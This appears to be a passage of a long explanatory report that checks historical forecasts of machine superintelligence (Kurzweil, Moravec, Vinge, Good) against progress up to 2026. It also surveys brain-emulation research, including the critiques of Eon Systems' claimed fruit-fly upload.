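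Fisher and Severini's best example is the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis, who looked at the same 28 milestones. Kurzweil saw an explosion coming, while Modis saw a slowdown. Both beliefs can be tested, and the exponential forecast for 2022 and the ceiling of 72 per cent have both failed. The question about intelligence is also less philosophical than it was when Fisher and Severini wrote, in January 2025. However intelligence is defined, AI systems can now do a good share of the freelance jobs in the test that Christiano cites. How closely the future must resemble the past is still a matter of outlook.

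Their most useful distinction is between "strong" transformationalists, who regard the outcome as certain, and "weak" ones, such as Bostrom, who regard it as likely. The strong position is much harder to defend because it requires certainty that machines can be intelligent, that historical trends will continue over the long run, and that progress will remain exponential. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is about 51 per cent. That would justify a great deal of worry or excitement, but it would not make the outcome inevitable.

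Confident claims of inevitability persist, often from people who could affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini quote Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the coming changes "unstoppable". They also find that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, avoids Kurzweil's cosmic language but treats technology as a force with its own fate. When the head of an AI company says that nobody can stop AI, he is partly predicting his own conduct, which he could change. His rivals will also take him to mean that he doesn't intend to stop.

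Even surveys of experts, which seem neutral, may reflect the assumption. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments about timing and relied on surveys that he had helped to run. About 68 per cent of the people in them came from conferences that the organisers had held, and only 31 per cent of those invited replied. People who think the subject is nonsense seldom attend such conferences, and many of those who answered had probably absorbed the forecasts that Bostrom was trying to avoid.

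Vinge was less of a fatalist than his best-known sentence suggests. It begins with "if", and he described what people would see if the Singularity were not coming. He reported that a minority of the experts at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the largest computers of the time could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and there might never be a Singularity. Computing power would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would look back on a golden age and "an end of progress". Computing power did not level off, which rules out this scenario.

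He also thought that people could influence what kind of Singularity they got. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", he wrote, and people are free to set the initial conditions, though the right nudge may not be clear. He hoped that linking people more closely to computers might be safer than building separate minds, but admitted that some of his suggestions for doing so were frightening too. Christiano's coin-flip estimate in 2026 also depends on what people choose, because it applies only if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way.

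## Has machine intelligence arrived on the predicted dates?

Several people who predicted ultra-intelligent machines also gave dates. Good and Vinge predicted when the machine itself would arrive. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted only when the hardware would be cheap enough to be worth using. Kurzweil predicted when machines would reach a certain level of ability, and he explained his prediction to the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006) in January 2006, nine months before the BBC film. Good's date has passed, and the others will all have passed by the end of 2030.

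| Forecaster | Wording | What counted as success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, mid-1960s | An ultra-intelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | A machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Greater-than-human intelligence in a computer, a network or a person closely linked to one | Open |
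| Moravec, 1998 | "computers suitable for humanlike robots will appear in the 2020s" | 100 trillion instructions per second for about $1,000 | Close |
| Kurzweil in ACM Ubiquity, 2006 | "by 2029 computers will be fully equal to humans" | Passing the Turing test, and one machine with the best human skills in every area | Open, with some areas already passed |

In 2000 the best computers could beat the world chess champion but could not hold a conversation, so Good's date was wrong by a wide margin. He was closer on the design. He thought the first ultra-intelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and would have to do many things at once. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks running on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

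Vinge gave a range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years. The thirty-year prediction in Vinge's own abstract ended in 2023. His standard is hard to apply because he counted people working closely with computers. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose reading his standard had already been met. But he also wrote that an intellectual runaway is the essence of the Singularity, and expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. No such runaway had happened by December 2026.

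Moravec changed his forecasts several times, as he describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s his supervisor John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. In 1974 he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in ten years, and at the end of the decade he raised that to twenty. By 2004 he expected personal computers to close it in about 2030. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold since 1974, and had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a crash programme.

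### A billionfold in twenty-five years

In a BBC article, van der Pool quoted Kurzweil as saying that computers were about a billion times more powerful than 25 years earlier and would improve by another factor of a billion in the next 25. Van der Pool attributed this to doubling every year, as did Kurzweil in ACM Ubiquity. But 25 yearly doublings multiply power by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. A billion is roughly 2³⁰, so a billionfold increase in 25 years requires thirty doublings, or one every ten months.

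| Doubling time | Gain over 25 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1 billion | What Kurzweil's claim requires |
| 1 year | 34 million | The rate he stated |
| 18 months | 100,000 | His later figures for 1939 to the 2020s |
| 2 years | 5,800 | Moore's revised pace for transistors |
| 2.5 years | 1,000 | Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 |

The claim about the past was also wrong. The processor in IBM's first personal computer, from 1981, ran about 330,000 instructions per second. Intel's fastest desktop chip at the time of the BBC film ran about 27 billion, or about 80,000 times as many. Falling prices improve the ratio a little, but not nearly enough to make the claim true. Kurzweil's later figures are consistent with this. In a talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the computing a dollar buys has risen 75 quadrillionfold since 1939, which is 56 doublings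 in about 85 years, or one every 18 months.

Progress since 2006 has been slower still, at least by the usual measure, calculations per second per dollar. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that this figure doubled about every two and a half years, or every two years for the chips that AI researchers favoured. Kurzweil told the BBC to expect a billionfold gain over 25 years. If the two-and-a-half-year pace holds until 2031, the gain over that period will be about a thousandfold.

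Kurzweil has one good defence: programs improve as well. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computing it took to train a neural network to recognise images as well as the best system of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Combining that rate with the slower rate for graphics chips gives a doubling about every ten and a half months, almost exactly what he needed. But his prediction was about computers, and seven years of progress on one task is a short record to extrapolate over 25 years.

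### How much computing a brain does

Hardware parity also depends on the brain's computing power, which nobody has measured directly. In the 1980s Moravec estimated it by taking the billion instructions per second needed to match a retina and multiplying by a compromise scaling factor. In 1998 he instead multiplied by the full ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, 100,000, and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

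He checked the answer against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody knows the true fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would sound just as plausible.

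Kurzweil assumed that matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a detailed review of the question. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. Each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling each signal might take between one calculation and a hundred. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ calculations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Another method sets an upper limit based on energy use. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task needs more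 than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

For supercomputers, the disagreement between the central estimates hardly matters, because the fastest machine passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, 10¹⁵ in 2008 and 10¹⁶ in 2011, one year later than Kurzweil predicted. If Carlsmith's high estimate is right, which is unlikely, even supercomputers have not reached hardware parity. The fastest publicly ranked one in late 2025 was more than 500 times too slow.

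For cheap computers the disagreement matters because, when prices halve every two and a half years, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by eight years. Grace (2015), founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, found that prices that year were within about a factor of three of Moravec's projection. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $1,999 graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, half of Moravec's target per dollar, with five years of the 2020s left. His figure counts a different kind of instruction, and the card needs a computer around it, but he was close. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, but it bought about 4 × 10¹³, some 230 times less. At the measured pace, $1,000 will buy that much computing power in about 2044.

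Kurzweil calculated his 2045 date for the Singularity from hardware prices, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶ for the whole species. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, by which time the computing power added each year would equal that of all human brains. In the mid-2040s the yearly addition would be a billion times larger, and he called this point the Singularity. AI Impacts asks why the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. Kurzweil gave no reason for choosing a billion rather than a thousand or a million, so the exact year means little even if his prices are right.

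Matching the brain's estimated computing speed was not enough to produce machine intelligence. Supercomputers had passed the middle estimates for the brain by 2011, but nobody could make one hold a sensible conversation. Vinge had expected this. He wrote that the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Training has taken more than one brain's worth of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A brain doing 10¹⁵ calculations per second would need more than 600 years to do as many.

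### What the machines could do by late 2026

Kurzweil's standard in 2006 was the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a version with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a long-standing bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, under much stricter rules that have three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. A longer interview gives a machine far more chances to contradict itself, and the judges know that much depends on the result.

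The test has also become less interesting than it was in 2006, because a machine now has to hide what it can do to pass as a person. In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, with the help of AI. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, against a previous record of four in a year.

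Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in eleven days. Sumner was the only engineer and supervised the work.

These results are well beyond what any one person can do, but they do not meet Kurzweil's standard, which covered every area. AI systems do only about 40 per cent of the freelance jobs in the test that Christiano cites. They are also poor judges of research. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer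 models, they did no better than chance.

Training could explain this pattern. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against its tests, so engineers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the right answers. They can't do that with a research plan whose value takes years to appear. Machines may therefore lag where good feedback is scarce, and progress there could take longer than the progress in mathematics suggests. None of these tests of machine ability involves physical work, although Moravec's forecast was about robots.

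Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 looks much more plausible than it did for most of the past twenty years. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping that date, though he said it would probably happen sooner. Progress in mathematics has been about as fast as anyone in 2006 imagined. But machines that can prove great theorems still misjudge which project to try next, and it is unclear whether such weak areas will catch up in three years.

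### Trained on data, not copied from the brain

The 2006 story described how machines would reach human intelligence. Van der Pool wrote that Kurzweil expected two breakthroughs by 2029, in understanding the human mind and building computers equal to its power. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity that researchers had already modelled about two dozen regions of the brain. He said the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and he expected scientists to have detailed mathematical models and simulations of every region by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. The mid-2020s have passed, and scientists do not have models of every region.

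The systems that solve open problems were built in another way. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set at random. They give it text, have it guess the next word, and adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many trillions of guesses, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The engineers then train it further by rewarding answers that people like or that a computer can check. The network is partly based on biology, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces programs like ChatGPT to designs from the 1950s and 1960s. But those designs used a very crude model of a neuron, and engineers didn't have to find out how a human brain understands a sentence to build ChatGPT.

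Kurzweil had seen evidence that engineers might be able to build intelligent machines without copying the brain, but he didn't draw that conclusion. In a letter to the magazine Commentary, answering a hostile review of his 2005 book, he described a Google program that had learned to translate between Arabic and English by comparing large numbers of texts, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He overrated its translations, which he thought were about as good as a professional's, and treated the program as one more sign of progress.

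Moravec came nearer in 1998. He noticed that programs for reading text and recognising speech had improved once they learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to process huge sets of training data and distil the results into programs that manufacturers would copy into many robots. With chatbots in place of robots, this is a fair description of the AI industry in 2026. But he was wrong to think that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were available. One trained model could serve millions of customers at once, so companies were willing to spend far more than that.

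If computers equal people by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about two of the three steps he based it on. $1,000 did not buy a brain's worth of computing in 2020, and scientists did not model the brain. His broader idea, that ability would follow from ever more computing, has held up well, and Moravec argued the same thing at greater length.

### Audits of Kurzweil's record

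Promoters often say that Kurzweil's predictions are 86 per cent accurate, a figure that comes from his own assessment. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86 per cent includes the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, which had not come true by the end of 2009. He expected them to come true within a few years, and argued that the book made its predictions by decade.

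Some of the marks Kurzweil gave his own predictions are fair. No translating telephone was on sale in June 2009, but by December people could buy several as apps. Other marks depend on reading the prediction generously. He counted his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as true because people clipped music players to their blouses. He also counted his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use as true because manufacturers used them in image sensors. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found the predictions hard to score for a similar reason.

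Stuart Armstrong, who with Kaj Sotala had examined the 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, asked volunteers to assess the predictions in the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil the results* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that right and wrong predictions for 2009 were about equally common, which Armstrong considered pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead. A reader's comment under the results explains part of the gap between this 50 per cent and Kurzweil's 86 per cent. Armstrong and Kurzweil had divided the text into predictions differently. Sentences such as "computers are embedded in clothing" can also mean always, usually or at least once, and Kurzweil tended to read them in the weakest sense.

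In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. He split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. They all agreed that five statements were false, all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people cannot tell who is in the room.

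The volunteers rated the predictions from their own impressions, and they were readers of a forum with strong views about AI. Their ratings of a typical statement differed by about one point on the scale. But they rated two thirds of the statements false or weakly false, which is too large a share for those differences to explain. Kurzweil lost a few points because the deadline was strict. He had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place at a distance, and the pandemic made both true a few months after the deadline.

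Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions come true, but ten years late or after twice as long as he says. Anyone can test this in 2029 and 2039. AI already fits the "twice as long" rule badly, because doubling the time would move his 1999 forecast for 2029 to 2059. He was much too early about virtual reality and roughly on time about AI, so an average over 105 statements about phones, schools, privacy and intelligence is little help in judging whether 2029 is right.

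A percentage also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions*, a comparison of well-known forecasters, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent and explains that he mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made bad ones. Someone could predict every year that the Singularity will not happen the next year and be right every time until it happened.

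### The sceptics' forecasts

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) judged both sceptics and enthusiasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Their five cases included Kurzweil's book, Searle's Chinese room and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI. People who said that the Singularity was not coming soon should be judged the same way.

In 2006, Orlowski forecast in The Register that the Singularity was receding, because he thought software was getting worse. Many people who used office programs at the time would have agreed about the software. But he was wrong about the direction of progress, which is a worse mistake than getting a date wrong. The programs that mattered were the ones that learn, and Hernandez and Brown found that these became 44 times more efficient in seven years.

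In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves accepted that hardware would improve, but argued that faster hardware would only run today's programs faster. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and funded a brain research institute in Seattle, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked with him. They argued that clever software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and doubted that this could arrive on Kurzweil's schedule. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. Insights into the brain came at irregular intervals, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that they were speeding up. They thought the Singularity would be "a very long time coming".

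AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument about when software could be as good as a person. They thought such software would have to come from understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by 2045. They rejected building from scratch because AI research was a long way from that goal and did not seem to be improving exponentially. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measure of progress in brain research or AI, so a reader could not tell whether slow progress would still be enough.

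Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. Neuroscientists have not produced the understanding that Kurzweil promised for the mid-2020s, and the complexity brake is a reasonable account of why. They were wrong about building machine intelligence from scratch. In 2012, a year after their essay, a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in the leading image recognition contest from about 26 per cent to 15, and AI researchers turned to large trained networks. Allen and Greaves had shared Kurzweil's assumption that building clever machines would depend on understanding the brain, and disagreed only about how long it would take. Their doubt that a runaway in machine intelligence would happen by 2045 has not been proved wrong yet, but the main reason they gave for it no longer holds.

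A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. Kurzweil's best point was about the genome. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, as Allen and Greaves implied, those designs would require far more information than human DNA contains. Moravec had noticed this in 1998. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons, but a person has 100 trillion connections and only a few billion bits of genome. Most of the human brain must therefore consist of repeated structures that experience shapes.

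Artificial networks give this argument some support, since a fairly short program can produce a network with a trillion learned numbers. But the argument shows only that a simple recipe for intelligence probably exists, not how long people will take to find one. A genome also relies on a lot of machinery already present in the living cell.

Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) was more modest. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had just read Kurzweil's 2005 book. He allowed that people might have superintelligent AI, nanobots, uploaded brains and eternal life within a century, but thought this less likely than his fellow nerds did, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. In October 2026 he wrote a post called "The Mathocalypse" after OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central problems in his field. He had been too cautious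 about AI, though he had set no date for it. Nanobots, uploaded brains and eternal life have still not arrived, and his doubts about them look as reasonable as they did in 2008.

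## How close is anyone to copying a brain?

Progress in AI has done little to bring mind uploading closer. The systems that prove theorems learned from text and from trial and error, and nobody could use them to move a particular person into a computer, which would take a working copy of that person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) thoroughly review progress towards such copies in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

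They distinguish emulation from simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original without sharing its internal workings. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could learn to write like the diarist, but if a friend asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

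An emulation has to match the brain only down to a certain level of detail, and neuroscientists disagree about which level is enough. Modellers might be able to treat each neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent, or they might have to track the individual proteins at each connection.

### Recording, mapping and running

Copying a brain involves recording its activity while it is alive, mapping its structure after death, and then running a model built from both on a computer, ideally with a body to control. The map shows which neurons connect, and the recordings show how the connected neurons behave.

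Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each neuron fire. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. It records many neurons at once, but most recordings take one to thirty pictures a second, too few to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Electrodes can detect individual spikes but record from far fewer neurons.

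| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map | Cost of a map at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | Complete since 1986 | $30,000 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80 per cent | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | $10 million |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete since 2024 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | $7 billion |
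| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | One cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | $8.6 trillion |

The human recordings come from patients already having open brain surgery and typically last ten to twenty minutes. A hundred neurons is about one in every 860 million of the brain's neurons. Better microscopes will not easily close the gap, because light scatters in brain tissue and blurs single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains at this resolution to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone who wants to emulate a person will therefore have to work out most of what the neurons do from the map alone.

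Mapping has gone much better, partly because a dead brain doesn't move. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The team that mapped the worm took about fifteen years and traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The FlyWire consortium finished mapping a female fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 33 person-years of checking. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the largest map so far, which took a decade. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They add that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

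Computers can already simulate a network with about as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They had no map of the individual connections, so they used brain scans to estimate how strongly each small block of tissue connects to the others and filled in the rest at random. The network reproduced some patterns in the scans, but it doesn't contain any person's memories. Matching the brain's size, the subject of Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts, is therefore a small part of copying a brain.

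Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but nobody has emulated the animal. The best models crawl in a realistic zigzag but do not learn, search for mates or sleep. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons in living worms and recorded which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

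Deng, an MIT researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone "does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". That is probably right for the worm, but the worm may be an unusually bad case. Most of its neurons do not fire in spikes, so the simple models that work for other animals work poorly for it. Few people have worked on the problem, and they have had little money.

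### The price of a human map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than the US government spends in a year. At $1 per neuron, it would cost $86 billion, about a third of the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money.

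*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. The cost took about four decades to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would reach $1 in about 2060. To get there by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

The cost per neuron might fall faster than before, because correcting tracing errors has cost far more than taking the pictures, and newer tracing programs make at most a tenth as many errors. But the cost per neuron for a fish does not apply directly to a person. Microscopes have to photograph all the tissue, including the long fibres between neurons, and a human brain has about fifty times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that a team from Harvard and Google mapped, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting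 each neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. The team had fully checked 104 cells when it published the map in 2024.

The pictures would also be hard to store. A human brain photographed at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks, before compression. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine factories the size of modern chip plants, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel. The result would be a map without the recordings or chemical information that the worm researchers needed.

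### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two earlier projects promised results much sooner. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of rodent brains. In a 2009 TED talk he said scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

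Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the Human Brain Project in 2014, complaining that its aims were too narrow and its management was poor. Many also thought a simulation of the whole brain was premature. The organisers replaced the project's leadership the next year and shifted its focus to tools. By the time it ended in 2023, the project had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing service for researchers and many scientific papers, but it had not simulated a human brain.

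Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Its largest recent model represents part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons, around 2 per cent of the neurons in a rat's brain, and 14.2 billion connections. Each model neuron has a realistic shape and realistic electrical properties, and the model reproduced several laboratory experiments. But the team had no map to copy, so they placed neurons according to measured densities, let them connect where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the totals looked right.

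The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives a brain that is only statistically realistic. Many different settings of the neurons and connections can produce the same overall activity, so a match with experiments does not show that the model works as the rat's brain does. The method has a more basic fault for someone who hopes to be uploaded, because a person's memories presumably depend on how their connections differ from the average, and a statistically typical brain leaves those differences out.

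### The fruit fly of March 2026

By 2025 fly researchers had a real map of a whole brain, which Markram had lacked. In early March 2026 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video on X. On one side of the screen, a virtual fly walks across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats, while on the other side the neurons of a fly's brain light up. *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026), a mailing-list post, reproduces some of Wissner-Gross's commentary, in which he wrote that the fly was "not an animation" but a copy of a biological brain making a body move, and that emulating a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind".

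On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, made the claim more plainly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), writing that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and was "a real uploaded animal". He presented it as a step towards uploading people, which he said would free them from illness and death and make them fast enough to keep up with AI. Moravec had offered much the same reason for uploading in the 1980s.

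The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes the endorsements. Elon Musk wrote "wow", Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his efforts to stop ageing, wrote "this is amazing", and Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's ally, wrote "this is a living being…online". Two days after Andregg's post, Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that scientists had uploaded a fruit fly's brain.

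On 10 March Eon Systems explained its method in a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which is much more careful than the announcement. Eon had combined parts that other researchers had published. The most important was a model of the fly's brain that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built from the FlyWire map and described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses, or contact points, the map shows between the two neurons.

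Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum. When they tested the model's 164 predictions against experiments on real flies, 91 per cent were correct. This is a substantial result because it shows that wiring alone can carry a lot of information about function. However, most of the tests concerned two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae.

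Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" is probably the same figure, although Eon has not explained it. Philip Shiu now heads engineering at Eon and is one of the five people who wrote the brain emulation report. If the figure is his, it describes how well the brain model did without a body, not how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real fly.

The system in the video works in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

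1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, switches on the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the model's roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. The program reads a handful of neurons that in real flies carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk faster", "turn" or "groom".
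4. Control programs in a virtual body called NeuroMechFly carry out the instruction, and the fly's new position changes what it senses.

The control programs had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies, so the brain model does not move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, but the system leaves these neurons out. Eon compares its shortcut to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also acknowledge that activity in the visual part of the brain is "somewhat decorative", because it barely influences the simulated fly's behaviour. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories.

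Wissner-Gross was right that nobody had drawn the fly's walk frame by frame. But the brain was not producing the walk, though a viewer who sees the brain flicker as the fly walks will naturally suppose that it was.

### Objections from supporters of uploading

Some of the angriest critics want uploading to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on whole brain emulation, published a rebuttal within weeks. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk and groom on its own hides the brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the body still takes a tidy step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing for the fly to do at each moment.

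In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne and the author of a book in favour of preserving brains, imagines replacing the whole brain model with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The designers of NeuroMechFly had already published a similar video made without a connectome.

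Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who thinks most people are wrong to refuse uploading, had advised Eon privately. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he says his most important advice was not to claim an uploaded fly without very good evidence, and that the company ignored it. Robin Hanson, an economist who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth accused the company of trying to steal a future victory from fly researchers to attract investors. He thinks a real fly upload is probably years to decades away, and a human upload is many decades away, perhaps centuries.

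These critics have their own reason to object, since a discredited claim could damage the respectability their field has only recently gained. That does not weaken their technical criticism, most of which Eon confirms in its own post. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said it was fair to say the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

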